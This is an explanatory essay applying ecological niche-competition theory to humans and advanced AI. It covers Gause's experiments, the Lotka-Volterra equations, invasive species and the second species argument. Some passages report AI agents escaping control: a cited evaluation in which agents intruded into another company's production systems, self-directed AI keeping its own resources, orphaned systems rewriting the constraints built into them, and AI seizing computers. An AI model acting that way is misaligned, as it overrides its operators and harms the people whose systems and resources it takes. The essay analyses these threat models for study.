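# Will humans and advanced AI compete for the same niche? The early period of overlap and the prospects for coexistence

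## What would it mean for humans and AI to share a niche?

Human–AI niche competition is the idea, taken from ecology, that people and advanced AI systems may come to depend on the same limited resources or do the same work, and that people may lose out as a result. Advanced AI here means systems that can do most of the work people do at comparable or lower cost. Some writers expect the overlap to be greatest soon after such systems appear and to shrink once AI turns to resources people have little use for, such as sunlight in space. On that view, most of the danger would lie in the early period, and people and AI could live side by side in the long run.

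### The ecological terms

A niche is the set of resources and conditions a population depends on, though ecologists have defined the word in different ways. *The species chromatogram, a new graphical method*, a paper on measuring niches, traces three of these definitions. In 1917, Joseph Grinnell used the word for the place a species occupies. In 1927, Charles Elton used it for a species' role in the food chain. In 1957, Evelyn Hutchinson defined it as the environmental conditions in which a species can grow, maintain itself and reproduce. For people and AI systems in an economy, the niche includes both the work they do, which resembles Elton's role, and the inputs they consume, which resemble Hutchinson's conditions.

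The word "niche" has long been used outside biology. *Conceptualising research environments using biological niche concepts* (2025) notes its use in business studies, among other fields. A café has a niche in this sense. It depends on office workers who want coffee at eight in the morning, a shopfront they walk past, staff, beans and electricity.

Niche overlap is the degree to which two populations depend on the same limited resources or do the same work. Two cafés on one street overlap almost completely, while a café and a nightclub on that street share few customers. Overlap does harm only when a shared resource is scarce, so the two cafés can compete for customers but not for air. Macmillan's *Competition Is a Negative Interaction*, a biology textbook chapter, ties competition to the use of a limiting resource.

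The same chapter distinguishes a species' fundamental niche, which its physiology allows, from its realized niche, which its competitors leave to it. Similarly, a translator whose clients switch to software can translate as well as before but has lost the paid part of the niche. Ecologists call it competitive exclusion when a competitor uses the limiting resource more effectively and the other population disappears because its realized niche has shrunk to nothing.

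Resource competition is harm done by using up or bidding up what another party needs, without attacking them. A café does this when it offers its neighbour's landlord twice the rent and the neighbour has to close. If the owner smashes the neighbour's windows instead, the harm is done by force, which makes it direct conflict. Ecologists draw a similar line between exploitative and interference competition. Macmillan's *Competition can occur through exploitation or direct interference* gives the example of desert rodents and ants, which harm each other simply by eating the same seeds; interference begins when a competitor defends the food or turns aggressive. Among people the line can blur, because the law enforces purchases. A tenant farmer whose landlord accepts a better offer from a data-centre company loses the field through resource competition, but bailiffs may use force to remove the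 farmer if he or she stays.

### Work and inputs

Arguments about humans and AI often conflate overlap in labour with overlap in inputs. Humans and AI overlap in labour when an AI system drafts contracts that a paralegal used to draft, and in inputs when a data centre and a town draw on the same power grid, river and supply of building land.

Machines can compete with people for work without competing much for resources, and they can compete for resources without competing for work. A translation program can take over most of a profession's work while adding little to anyone's electricity bill. A warehouse of bitcoin-mining machines can strain a district's power supply without taking anyone's job.

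Labour overlap can reduce what workers can buy by pushing down wages, and input overlap can reduce it further by pushing up the price of necessities. If wages fell by a fifth and the price of necessities rose by a quarter, a worker's wage would buy only 64% as many necessities as before (0.8 ÷ 1.25 = 0.64).

AI that moved into space could therefore use different resources from people and still compete with them for work. An orbiting data centre with its own solar panels would take no power from the ground, but it could still do the accounts of every firm on Earth over a radio link. In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) imagined a similar arrangement, in which research divisions in space send new product designs to a parent company on Earth and receive market feedback.

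On the input side, the requirements of human bodies and of computers coincide only in part.

| Requirement | People | Computers that run AI | Where they coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Food, at roughly 100 watts per body; fuel and electricity for homes and machines | Electricity | Electricity directly; food indirectly, since a field can hold crops or solar panels |
| Air | Oxygen | None | Nowhere |
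| Temperature | A narrow range, which clothing and heating widen | Cooling to carry off waste heat | Little |
| Water | Drinking, washing, irrigation | Cooling in many data centres; chip manufacture | Wherever water is scarce |
| Land | Farms, homes, living ecosystems | Data centres, power plants, mines | Sites that suit both |
| Minerals | Fertiliser; metals for buildings, vehicles and tools | Silicon, copper, aluminium, gallium, tantalum and others | Many metals |
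| Chips | Phones, cars, hospital equipment | Processors and memory | Factory capacity |
| Upkeep | Care and services from other people | Repair and replacement, at present largely by people | Human labour, for now |

Requirements that only people have can reduce competition with machines, but they can also leave people exposed to harm. Moravec observed that the sunlit vacuum of space is benign for electronics and lethal for living tissue, so machines have somewhere to go where nobody lives. However, machines that need no oxygen, soil or mild climate also lose nothing directly when these deteriorate. Ecologists use the term amensalism for an interaction that harms one party and leaves the other unaffected, and low niche overlap doesn't prevent it.

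### The early-overlap argument

The claim about timing has five steps.

1. People build AI out of their own technology. It runs on chips from existing factories, power from existing grids and buildings on ordinary land.
2. AI therefore begins by using resources that people use. It also begins by doing work that people do, since that is the work for which someone will pay.
3. As AI becomes more capable, it gains access to resources that suit it better than they suit people, and perhaps takes up work that no person could do. Overlap then falls, which is niche divergence.
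4. After divergence, neither population gains much by taking what the other lives on, and both can persist indefinitely. This is coexistence, which does not imply that they are equal or that both do well.
5. The harm to people depends on what happens before divergence: how long the overlap lasts, how fast AI's demands grow, and whether people keep enough income, land and energy to get through.

The first two steps describe the present, and the third is a forecast. The fourth does not necessarily follow from the third, because a population that finds a better source of energy may keep using the old one, as people kept burning wood after they adopted coal. An AI industry able to build power stations in orbit would probably also be able to outbid or overpower people on Earth, so AI may become able to leave at about the same time as it becomes able to take the resources people use here.

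The length of the overlap matters a lot because growth compounds. If, for illustration, AI's electricity use doubled every two years, it would grow 32-fold in ten years and 1,024-fold in twenty. Some losses would also be permanent, since a population that has died out does not come back when its competitor leaves.

Two recent essays make the argument explicitly, and both are speculative. *The Limits to AIs* (2026), which the chemist Ugo Bardi wrote with the AI model Claude, starts from competitive exclusion. AI runs on electricity, which it would get mainly from solar panels, while people use land mostly to grow food. The two would therefore compete for land, and humans "risk being paneled out" even if neither side attacks the other. In the essay's extreme case, panels cover the whole planet and nothing biological survives.

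Bardi nevertheless calls the competition for land "transient". Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live, and he estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the Earth's ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for humans. Space offers even more sunlight. He compares the eventual boundary between panels and people to a treeline, the altitude above which trees give way to grass. In his version of coexistence, people would keep the temperate and polar regions but live in smaller numbers, on land stripped of its ores, and recycle metal from the ruins of the previous civilization.

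The point about deserts weakens Bardi's own alarm. If the best sites for solar panels are places where few people live, AI could grow considerably before it needed farmland. How bad the early period would be then depends on how much power AI would demand before putting panels in orbit became cheaper than putting them on another hectare of land, which Bardi does not estimate. He labels his closing section, which predicts that AI will be merciful, "highly speculative".

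*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar end state through economics. It predicts that artificial superintelligences (ASI), AI systems far more capable than people, would trade among themselves too fast and too obscurely for people to take part, and would come to value resources that people do not. It gives these resources joke names such as "hyperwaffles" because, it argues, nobody today could understand them. Human economies would return to crafts, care work and farming, and later generations might feel as if superintelligence had never happened. Humans and AI would differ in the work they do, which Bardi hardly discusses, as well as in the resources they use.

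A commenter asked why people should expect to survive while a maturing superintelligence worked all this out. It might, for instance, block the sun for a year or ten to gain computing power, and only by doing so learn how to manage without other biospheres. The author conceded the main point, replying that separation described a possible end state, not the path to it, and that "The transition would be extremely dangerous." When asked about shared resources, the author added that the model would fail if AI ran short of them early on, before it had developed alternatives, which is the period in dispute. The author also agreed that avoiding superintelligence altogether would be best, but expected someone to create it by accident.

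### Earlier versions

The component ideas are much older. The writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, in June 1863. He proposed that people were "creating our own successors", and that usefulness to humans shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals. Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them, but he ended the article by calling for every machine to be destroyed.

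The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1990), writing in *Artificial Life*, expected artificial organisms to start as simple tools that serve human needs. Economic and political pressure would then drive their abilities up to the human level or past it, which "may engender competition with humans". Because this competition arises only once the machines are highly capable, the account fits the early-overlap argument only if "early" means the years after AI reaches human ability, not the first decades of computing. On that reading, overlap is low while machines are simple, rises as they learn to do what people do, and falls again if they move on to other activities.

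Moravec described how machines might move away from the places people use. His book *Mind Children* (1988) predicted machines that could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. In his 1993 essay, the first fully automated companies work in familiar industrial settings near cities. Later ones seek cheaper sites that people find too hot, too dry, too poisonous or too remote, and research then moves out into the solar system. *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in *Wired* by the computer scientist Bill Joy, quotes a more severe outcome from Moravec's later book *Robot*. In a completely free market, robot industries compete with one another for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach", and people who cannot afford the necessities of life die out. This is purely competition for resources, and the robots' main rivals are other robots. Moravec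 thought taxation would probably give people some relief.

### AI as property and AI as an independent agent

AI systems are currently property, so their owners receive what they earn. The fee for a paralegal's work done by AI goes to a company and through it to shareholders, and a firm signs the contract when a data centre outbids a farm for water. For now, then, competition between AI and humans is competition between people who own AI and people who live by their labour. In Moravec's essay, owners keep collecting dividends after full automation while other people lose their wages, until voters tax the robot industries to pay everyone a pension and gradually lower the retirement age towards birth. Resource competition of this kind would not by itself end the human species, since the owners would remain, but it could ruin many people.

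An AI system acts as an independent agent when it keeps the resources it obtains and spends them on its own upkeep and growth, which requires no feelings or ambitions. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, call an AI instance "aligned" if it gives up some of its resources to provide a service to humans, and "self-directed" if it puts everything into its own replication. Lineages of models compete for computing power, capital and attention, and whichever behaviour leads to more copies becomes more common without anyone intending it.

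Legal ownership of an AI system does not determine which description fits it. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI failed to keep the agents under control, but they were not supporting themselves, so they had not become independent competitors.

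Moravec thought property could become a competitor by accident. In a 1995 interview in Elon University's collection of predictions, he imagined a company that goes out of business and leaves its research division unsupervised in space. The result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". In the 1993 essay, these orphaned divisions rewrite themselves, and the laws people built into them stop constraining them because no voters or customers are near enough to matter.

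Whether people would benefit from AI leaving the human economy depends on who receives its earnings. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* warns that forcing a superintelligence to stay would prolong the struggle over the same resources. Moravec's pension requires AI to stay, since a government can tax only the companies it can reach. His reasoning is stronger for AI that people own, because its earnings pass through firms and shareholders, and people would lose a source of income if it left. If AI already keeps its own earnings, people may have no income to lose, and a government that tried to stop it from leaving would risk turning competition for resources into direct conflict.

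## When can two competitors live side by side?

Bardi and *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* both predict that people and AI will coexist once they depend on different resources. Ecologists have studied how different two competitors must be to coexist, first in test tubes and later in forests, lakes and computer models. Their equations show how a temporary overlap can do lasting harm.

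### Competitors in a test tube

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Russian biologist Georgii Gause described experiments on single-celled organisms that eat bacteria. He put 20 *Paramecium aurelia* and 20 *Paramecium caudatum* into a tube and replaced the liquid every day with a fresh dose of bacteria, so that food arrived at a fixed rate. When he grew either species alone, it multiplied quickly, then slowed and levelled off. When he grew them together, both multiplied for about eight days, until they were using all the food. After that, *P. aurelia* increased and *P. caudatum* dwindled. In further experiments of this kind, one species always displaced the other completely.

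P. aurelia never attacked P. caudatum. Gause thought it won mainly because it multiplied faster. He removed a tenth of the liquid every day to count the organisms in it, and P. aurelia replaced its losses sooner, taking some of its rival's food in the process. But the winner depended on the conditions. The bacteria in these tubes produced waste that slowed P. caudatum. Gause and two colleagues found that P. caudatum bred faster than P. aurelia without those bacteria, although P. aurelia still tolerated waste products better.

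P. caudatum did survive alongside a third species, P. bursaria. According to Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, P. caudatum and P. aurelia both ate mainly floating bacteria, whereas P. bursaria ate mainly yeast. Diet may not be the whole explanation. *Ingredients for protist coexistence*, a later paper on this pairing, describes P. bursaria as hosting green algae and possibly producing chemicals that affect its rivals.

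The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, stated the general rule as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He illustrated it with a bank that has only two depositors and pays one of them 2 percent interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, from each in proportion to the balance. The depositor with the better rate eventually has everything, but if the two start with equal balances, it takes about 70,000 years for that depositor to hold 99.9 percent of the money. So a tiny advantage decides the outcome only if conditions stay the same for long enough.

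Hardin argued that no experiment could refute the competitive exclusion principle by itself. If two similar species keep living together, an ecologist can always suppose that they differ in some way nobody has noticed. The principle therefore can't establish that people would disappear. People and computers are not complete competitors anyway, since only people need oxygen and food. Whether they could coexist depends on how much they overlap, and the principle alone doesn't specify how much is too much.

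### The competition equations

The mathematicians Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka developed equations that do give an answer. They build on a simpler equation for one population living alone:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the size of the population and dN/dt is the rate at which it changes. The growth rate r is how fast the population would grow if nothing were scarce, and K is the carrying capacity. The part in brackets is the share of the room that is vacant. In one of Gause's experiments with P. caudatum, r was 2.309 a day and K was 375. After one day the tube held about 20 individuals and was 94.5 percent vacant, so the population was growing at nearly its full rate. By the fourth day it held 369, and growth had almost stopped.

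When a second population uses some of the same resources, it takes up room as well:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + αN₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + βN₁)/K₂)

The new term α is an overlap coefficient, the number of places for population 1 that one member of population 2 takes up. If α is 0, population 2 has no effect on population 1, and if α is 1, each member of population 2 takes up as much room as one more member of population 1 would. The coefficient β measures the effect of population 1 on population 2, and it can be very different from α. In one experiment, Gause estimated that one Stylonychia, another single-celled organism, took the place of 5.5 P. caudatum, while one P. caudatum took the place of only 0.12 Stylonychia.

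To work out which population survives, suppose population 2 has filled its environment, so N₂ = K₂, and a few members of population 1 arrive. N₁ is then close to zero, so the bracket in the first equation is about 1 − αK₂/K₁. The newcomers increase if this is positive, which means αK₂ < K₁. Similarly, a few members of population 2 can increase in an environment full of population 1 only if βK₁ < K₂. These two tests give four outcomes.

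| | Population 1 can increase when rare (αK₂ < K₁) | Population 1 cannot increase when rare (αK₂ > K₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Population 2 can increase when rare (βK₁ < K₂) | Both coexist | Population 2 wins |
| Population 2 cannot increase when rare (βK₁ > K₂) | Population 1 wins | Whichever starts far enough ahead wins |

Coexistence requires each population to limit itself more than it limits the other. One more member of population 2 uses up a fraction 1/K₂ of its own population's room and α/K₁ of population 1's. The condition αK₂ < K₁ means the first fraction is larger. If the two carrying capacities are equal, both competition coefficients must be below 1.

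When neither population can increase from small numbers, the result depends on the starting numbers of each and can be hard to predict. This may help explain some experiments Hardin cites, in which the ecologist Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle in closed containers for more than a decade. One species always died out, but under some conditions it was not always the same one, however carefully Park's group controlled the containers.

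The growth rates r₁ and r₂ appear in neither test. They normally affect only how soon the outcome arrives, but under steady losses they can also affect what it is. Without the daily removals, Gause's figures would put his two Paramecium species in an almost exact tie. With P. aurelia as population 1, αK₂ is 1.64 × 64, or about 105, and K₁ is also 105. The removals broke the tie in favour of the faster breeder. If wars or disasters repeatedly destroyed both human communities and data centres, whichever recovered faster would gain a similar advantage.

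Chance can also eliminate a population that competes just as well as its rival. Badali and Zilman (2019), in *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion in a population*, calculated how long two equally matched populations coexist when births and deaths are random. If their niches don't overlap, the average time until one dies out rises exponentially with carrying capacity, so large populations are practically safe. If their niches overlap completely, that time rises far more slowly, because nothing restores the balance between the populations after one has a run of bad luck.

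### Niche differences and fitness differences

In *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000), the ecologist Peter Chesson distinguished two ways in which a mechanism can help competitors coexist. It can be stabilizing, by making members of each population compete more with one another than with the other population. It can also be equalizing, by making the two populations more evenly matched. Ecologists often speak of niche differences, which favour coexistence, and fitness differences, meaning differences in overall competitive strength, which favour exclusion.

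Both quantities follow from the equations above. Niche overlap is ρ = √(αβ), and the strength of population 1 relative to population 2 is f = (K₁/K₂) × √(β/α). The two coexist when

ρ < f < 1/ρ

This is the same pair of tests in a different form. At an overlap of 0.9, the two populations can coexist only if the stronger is at most 1.11 times as strong as the weaker. The limit rises to 2 times at an overlap of 0.5 and 10 times at 0.1.

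The gap in competitive strength between people and AI would probably widen as AI improved. If AI became a hundred times as strong, overlap would have to fall below 0.01 for the two to coexist. Matching AI's abilities, through better education or brain implants, for example, would be equalizing and could delay people's exclusion. But Chesson regards stabilizing mechanisms as essential, so people would still need something to live on that AI did not take. Overlap and competitive strength are not fully independent, because α and β appear in both formulas. A person who changes occupation may overlap less with AI and also become a stronger or weaker competitor.

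### How competitors escape exclusion

In the 1950s the ecologist Robert MacArthur studied five species of warbler, small birds that eat insects in the spruce forests of the north-eastern United States. Each species spent most of its time in a different part of the tree and hunted somewhat differently, although all five had seemed to be doing the same thing. Fairly subtle niche differences can therefore allow competitors to live in the same place. People and AI might similarly divide the work within a single hospital.

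How different competitors must be to coexist depends on how quickly competition weakens as they become less alike. Hernández-García, López and colleagues (2009), in *Species competition*, modelled many species arranged along a line, for instance by the size of their prey. If each species competed about equally with everything within a certain range and hardly at all with anything beyond it, the survivors settled about 1.4 times that range apart. If competition fell off steeply even between near neighbours, very similar species could persist together. The paper also mentions technologies competing for a market as an example of competition for finite resources, so the reasoning has uses outside biology. A modest specialisation could protect a worker from software that does one narrow task, but probably not from a general system that is nearly as good at every neighbouring task.

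Ecologists disagree about how often competition matters in nature. *The Controversy over Interspecific Competition* (Schoener, 1982) discusses John Wiens's argument that substantial competition between many species is intermittent, perhaps even rare. For example, two species may eat the same seeds for years without harm and then suffer badly when the seeds run short.

Competition under such a shortage can drive two species to become less alike, which biologists call character displacement. On Galápagos islands where the small and the medium ground finch live together, their beaks differ clearly in size and they crack different seeds, while on islands with only one of them, its beak tends to be of intermediate size. The biologists Peter and Rosemary Grant watched character displacement happen on the island of Daphne Major, where large ground finches settled in 1982 and ate the big seeds that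 big-beaked medium ground finches also relied on. During a drought two decades later, the big-beaked medium finches starved in the greatest numbers, and the next generation of medium finches had smaller beaks.

The medium ground finches diverged from their competitor because the birds that overlapped most with it died. Niche divergence can thus save a population while badly harming many of its members. People can change occupations, so the process should be gentler for them, but a 55-year-old interpreter may not find new work that pays as well.

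Competitors can also coexist when their environment keeps changing. Many species of plankton live in the same water on light and a handful of nutrients, and in 1961 Evelyn Hutchinson asked why the best competitor does not eliminate the rest, a puzzle known as the paradox of the plankton. He proposed that conditions change before one species can eliminate the others. *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (Stevenson, 2022) tested this explanation in a computer model.

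Stevenson simulated two kinds of forager that differed only in how readily they reproduced. In constant conditions, ten of the fastest breeders invaded a population of a hundred slow breeders and eliminated it in all ten runs, after 654 generations on average. When summers and winters alternated, both kinds could persist, because the slow breeders entered winter with more food in store and the fast breeders recovered quickly in spring. They coexisted only within a narrow range of season lengths and breeding rates.

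Armstrong and McGehee (1980) describe a proof that two species can coexist on one resource even in a constant, uniform environment, but only if their numbers keep fluctuating. Neither this exception nor seasonal change offers people much reassurance. Seasons favour each competitor in turn, whereas technical progress has so far mostly favoured machines.

### A temporary overlap

A small calculation shows what happens when overlap is high for a while and then falls. Suppose that the human population has a carrying capacity of 100 without AI and a growth rate of 0.02 a year, and that AI stays at 400. These are index numbers chosen for illustration, not forecasts. With H for humans, the first competition equation becomes

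dH/dt = 0.02H(1 − (H + 400α)/100)

At an overlap coefficient of 0.5, AI takes up 0.5 × 400 = 200 units of room, twice what the human niche holds. Humans decline from 100 to about 69 in 10 years and to about 7 in 100 years. At 0.3, AI takes up 120 units, still more than the niche holds, so humans decline more slowly.

| Length of the overlap | Humans left at overlap 0.5 | Humans left at overlap 0.3 |
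|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 69 | 80 |
| 50 years | 23 | 43 |
| 100 years | 7 | 25 |
| 200 years | 1 | 12 |

The length of the overlap matters as well as its strength. An overlap of 0.3 that lasts a century leaves 25, far fewer than the 69 who remain after a decade at 0.5.

If overlap falls to 0.1, AI takes up only 40 units, which leaves room for 60 humans. After a 10-year overlap, the human population drifts down from 69 to 60 and stays there. After a 100-year overlap, it grows back from 7 towards 60, but takes about 165 years to reach 30. Even this slow recovery is optimistic, because in the equation a population never quite reaches zero, whereas a small real population can die out by chance or lose the skills it needs to recover.

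The calculation also shows that a move by AI to other resources helps people only if overlap falls by a larger factor than AI grows. The room AI takes from people is αA, the overlap coefficient multiplied by the amount of AI. If overlap fell from 0.5 to 0.1 while AI grew from 400 to 2,000, AI would still take up 200 units and people would keep dwindling. An AI industry that got most of its energy in space could rely on the Earth for a much smaller share of its needs and still take just as much from it.

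### How well the equations fit AI

AI systems multiply when someone pays for chips, buildings and electricity, not by breeding, so investment sets their growth rate. Investors may stop long before resources run out, or keep building on borrowed money after shortages have begun. Governments can also slow construction. In the equations, the growth rate r is a fixed property of the population, but for AI it depends largely on decisions that people can still influence.

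Carrying capacities can also rise. If AI helped invent better crops and cheaper power plants, the Earth could support more people. In the example, the human carrying capacity would have to triple to 300 to keep the population at 100 while AI took up 200 units. The same inventions would probably let AI grow too, so people would benefit only if their carrying capacity rose by more than AI's demands on it did.

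Scarcity also affects human numbers less directly than Paramecium numbers. People who lose income usually become poor before they die, and governments or relatives may support them. For the first decades of an overlap, H therefore works better as a measure of the goods and services people can afford. A fall from 100 to 69 would then mean living standards had dropped by almost a third, with few or no deaths.

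Ownership can reverse the sign of the overlap coefficient, α. If an AI system earns money for its owner, more AI gives that person more resources, and α is negative. It is also negative for the AI in Lo and Zhao's model that gives up resources to serve people. For someone who owns no AI and loses a job to it, α is positive, so no single coefficient fits all of humanity.

A benefit can also turn into harm. Gause found that in the first days of one experiment, P. aurelia helped P. caudatum grow, apparently because the tube held too many bacteria for a few P. caudatum to thrive. The competition coefficient was close to −1 at first but became positive as food ran short, and P. aurelia then displaced the species it had helped. This need not happen with AI, but people who gain from AI while resources are plentiful can't infer that they will still gain when resources are scarce.

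The largest difference between competition with AI and competition between two Paramecium species in a tube is that people could bargain with AI or its owners. They could agree to reserve farmland, a share of electricity or certain kinds of work for humans. Such an agreement would reduce overlap even if AI were able to use everything set aside.

In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on Hanson's blog, an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson asked what determines how far the best firm pulls ahead when several compete to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. One factor he listed was "niche density": "When each competitor can adapt to a different niche, they may all survive." He also expected smaller gaps between firms that need inputs from one another or can copy one another's ideas, and larger gaps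 where the first firm to grab a resource can hold it cheaply. He added that firms that own large shares in one another may mind less if a rival wins.

Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added others, including the ability to make and keep binding agreements to share the gains. He and Hanson disagreed about which factors would matter most. Yudkowsky focused on competitors whose output helps improve the competitors themselves, since these could pull ahead of everyone else. He also pointed out that an AI that seized poorly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs.

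Niche density gives some reason for optimism, but firms and people are only loosely comparable. A lawnmower company can redesign its product in a year or two, and if it fails, its employees can work elsewhere. People retrain slowly and need to eat in the meantime. Firms also find new niches because customers want different things. For people to do the same, they would need customers who wanted human work in particular and could pay for it.

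### Conditions that make competition severe

Competition between people and AI would be most severe if several of these conditions held at once:

- People and AI need the same scarce resource, and its supply can't grow as fast as AI's demand.
- Each additional unit of AI takes up a lot of what people live on, and there is little that only people can use or do.
- AI is much better than people at using what they share, so that even a small overlap is too much.
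- AI can keep growing after the shared resource runs short, because it also lives on other resources. It then limits people more than it limits itself.
- The overlap lasts for decades, or people lose land, savings or skills that they would need to recover from it.
- AI's demands grow faster than people can retrain, move or change their laws.
- Most people own no share in AI and receive little of what it earns.
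- Nobody can enforce an agreement that reserves resources or work for people.

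## What happened when one species moved into another's niche?

Humans have many times been the stronger species moving into another's niche. As they spread across the world, they began to use land, water and prey that other animals depended on, and many arguments about AI start from what happened to those animals.

### The second species argument

According to the second species argument, AI endangers people for the same reason people have endangered other species. AI Impacts' wiki page *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) describes this as one proposed route to human extinction or permanent loss of control and sets out the argument in three steps.

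1. Humans dominate other animals, and have driven some extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. When people and animals want the same land, people usually get it.
2. If another "species" surpasses people in those abilities, people will no longer decide what happens, and most of the good that the future could have held will be lost.
3. AI will become that species.

The page quotes several earlier versions of the argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the gorilla problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom responded to the idea of switching off a dangerous AI by asking why chimpanzees or Neanderthals never switched off humanity. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave the version closest to niche competition in a text the page dates to 2015. He wrote that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict, so people had better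 merge with AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes the argument as an aid to intuition but considers it far from airtight.

The second step is probably the weakest. Gorillas have lost control of their future to people, but they still exist. Someone who accepts the whole argument could expect anything for humans from extinction to a protected life on a reserve.

AI Impacts also lists objections to the first step. Elephants don't dominate moths, despite being much more intelligent. Calculators are better at arithmetic than anyone but don't dominate people, so it matters which cognitive abilities one means. Human power may also come less from individual brains than from culture, the ability to store knowledge and pass it on. This last objection is not very reassuring, because one AI system can pass what it has learned to another by copying a file.

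### Does the more intelligent species win?

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written by four AI researchers for the magazine Noema, disputes the first step by pointing out that less intelligent species have wiped out more intelligent ones (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023). In the Late Devonian, roughly 370 million years ago, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. This probably contributed to a mass extinction that removed three quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants.

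The essay names three ways one species drives another extinct: competing for resources, hunting or overconsuming it, or altering the climate or habitat it needs. Richards and colleagues think none of these applies to current AI, because people supply its energy, materials and chips, it cannot hunt, and its effect on the climate depends on how people choose to power it. They think mutualism is far more likely than competition because AI needs people to maintain it. They concede that a superintelligent AI might no longer need people if machines ran every mine, port, power plant and chip factory, but in 2023 they thought such an economy was unlikely for the foreseeable future.

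The Devonian plants did enormous damage without intelligence, but a large advantage in intelligence can also be dangerous. Most animals differ so little in intelligence that strength, poison or fast breeding can outweigh the difference, and humans are the only known case of a very large gap. A rhinoceros is far stronger than a person, but people with rifles, vehicles and a market for horn have brought rhinos close to extinction without bearing them any ill will.

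The claim about resources is also weaker than it looks. Electricity that runs a data centre cannot also heat a house, even if people supply it and decide where it goes. The argument also depends on what AI needs today, so it would no longer hold if those needs changed. Still, the essay usefully shifts the discussion to how one species eliminates another, since some ways have worked much more often than others.

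### What introduced species did

People have carried thousands of plant and animal species to places where they had not lived, some on purpose and some by accident. Each arrival is a rough experiment in what happens when a species enters an occupied niche.

Competition has turned out to be a surprisingly weak cause of extinction. Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, compared it with habitat loss and with interactions between levels of the food chain, such as predation. He concluded that competition from introduced species was unlikely to be a common cause of extinction among long-established residents, either worldwide or within most local communities. The ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines later reviewed every documented vertebrate extinction linked to an invasive species. Introduced predators such as foxes, cats and rats accounted for four fifths of them, and competition, disease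 and all other causes for the remaining fifth (The New York Times, 2008).

Sax explained the difference between predation and competition: "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives." A superior competitor is rarely superior everywhere. It may win in wet soil and lose in dry soil, or win until its own numbers hold it back, and the weaker species survives wherever the stronger one loses its advantage. The Nile perch, which people introduced to Lake Victoria in 1954 as a source of food, ate the native fish and left them no such refuge.

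Invasive predators have contributed to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species, which is 58 percent of modern extinctions in those groups. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* ranks predation as the main way invasive species have caused bird extinctions since 1500. New Zealand has lost 40 to 50 percent of its native bird species since people arrived, and *Responses of New Zealand forest birds to management of introduced mammals* attributes over half of those losses to introduced mammals that prey on birds.

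Islands make up 5.3 percent of the Earth's land but account for 75 percent of the known extinctions of birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles since 1500, according to *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates*. Island species tend to have small populations, nowhere to escape to and little experience of mammalian predators.

Introduced species are seldom the only cause of an extinction. IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, assessed invasive species in 2023. According to its *Media Release* on the assessment, they were a major factor in 60 percent of recorded animal and plant extinctions and the only driver in 16 percent. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* counts them as one driver in 261 of 782 animal extinctions and 39 of 153 plant extinctions. It also judges alien predators far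 more likely than alien competitors to eliminate a native species.

Researchers still disagree about what such tallies show. Gurevitch and Padilla (2004), in *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?*, questioned whether introduced species were generally responsible for widespread extinctions and called for a more critical look at the data. Ricciardi (2004) replied that a tally of global extinctions leaves out much of the damage, since a species can lose many of its populations and much of its range without dying out. Similarly, competition with AI could destroy the livelihoods of whole regions without driving humans extinct.

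Biologists dispute even the most notorious cases. Australia has lost at least 40 mammal species since European colonisation began in 1788. Wallach and Lundgren (2025), in *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, found no compelling evidence that foxes and cats were the main cause. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* (2026) rejects their data and conclusions and argues that several lines of evidence strongly implicate cats and foxes in most of the losses. Extinctions caused by competition will be even harder to identify, because competitors don't leave tooth marks on carcasses as predators do.

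Competition may therefore be undercounted, and in some groups it clearly matters more. *Invasive alien insects represent a clear but variable threat to biodiversity* reports that competition is the most common form of harm among introduced insects, and lists seven ants and two kinds of honeybee that drove native species locally extinct by outcompeting them. Among plants, *Xanthium strumarium*, a cocklebur native to the Old World, has almost disappeared from its range while an American relative has spread. *Interspecific competition with the American Xanthium orientale L* found in two years of garden experiments that the native plant grew less and ripened fewer fruits beside the American one.

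A species that seems to be outcompeting another can also be attacking or eating it. On Mauritius, residents reported that native day geckos vanished from some places less than 12 years after the giant Madagascar day gecko arrived. *Ecological Effects of the Invasive Giant Madagascar Day Gecko* does not establish the cause, but it describes the larger geckos behaving aggressively at flowers and sap that both kinds feed on. They may also eat the smaller geckos. In *The impacts of biological invasions*, Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2025) warn against assuming that similar species harm each other mainly by competing. Many invading crustaceans, for instance, displace native ones by killing and eating them.

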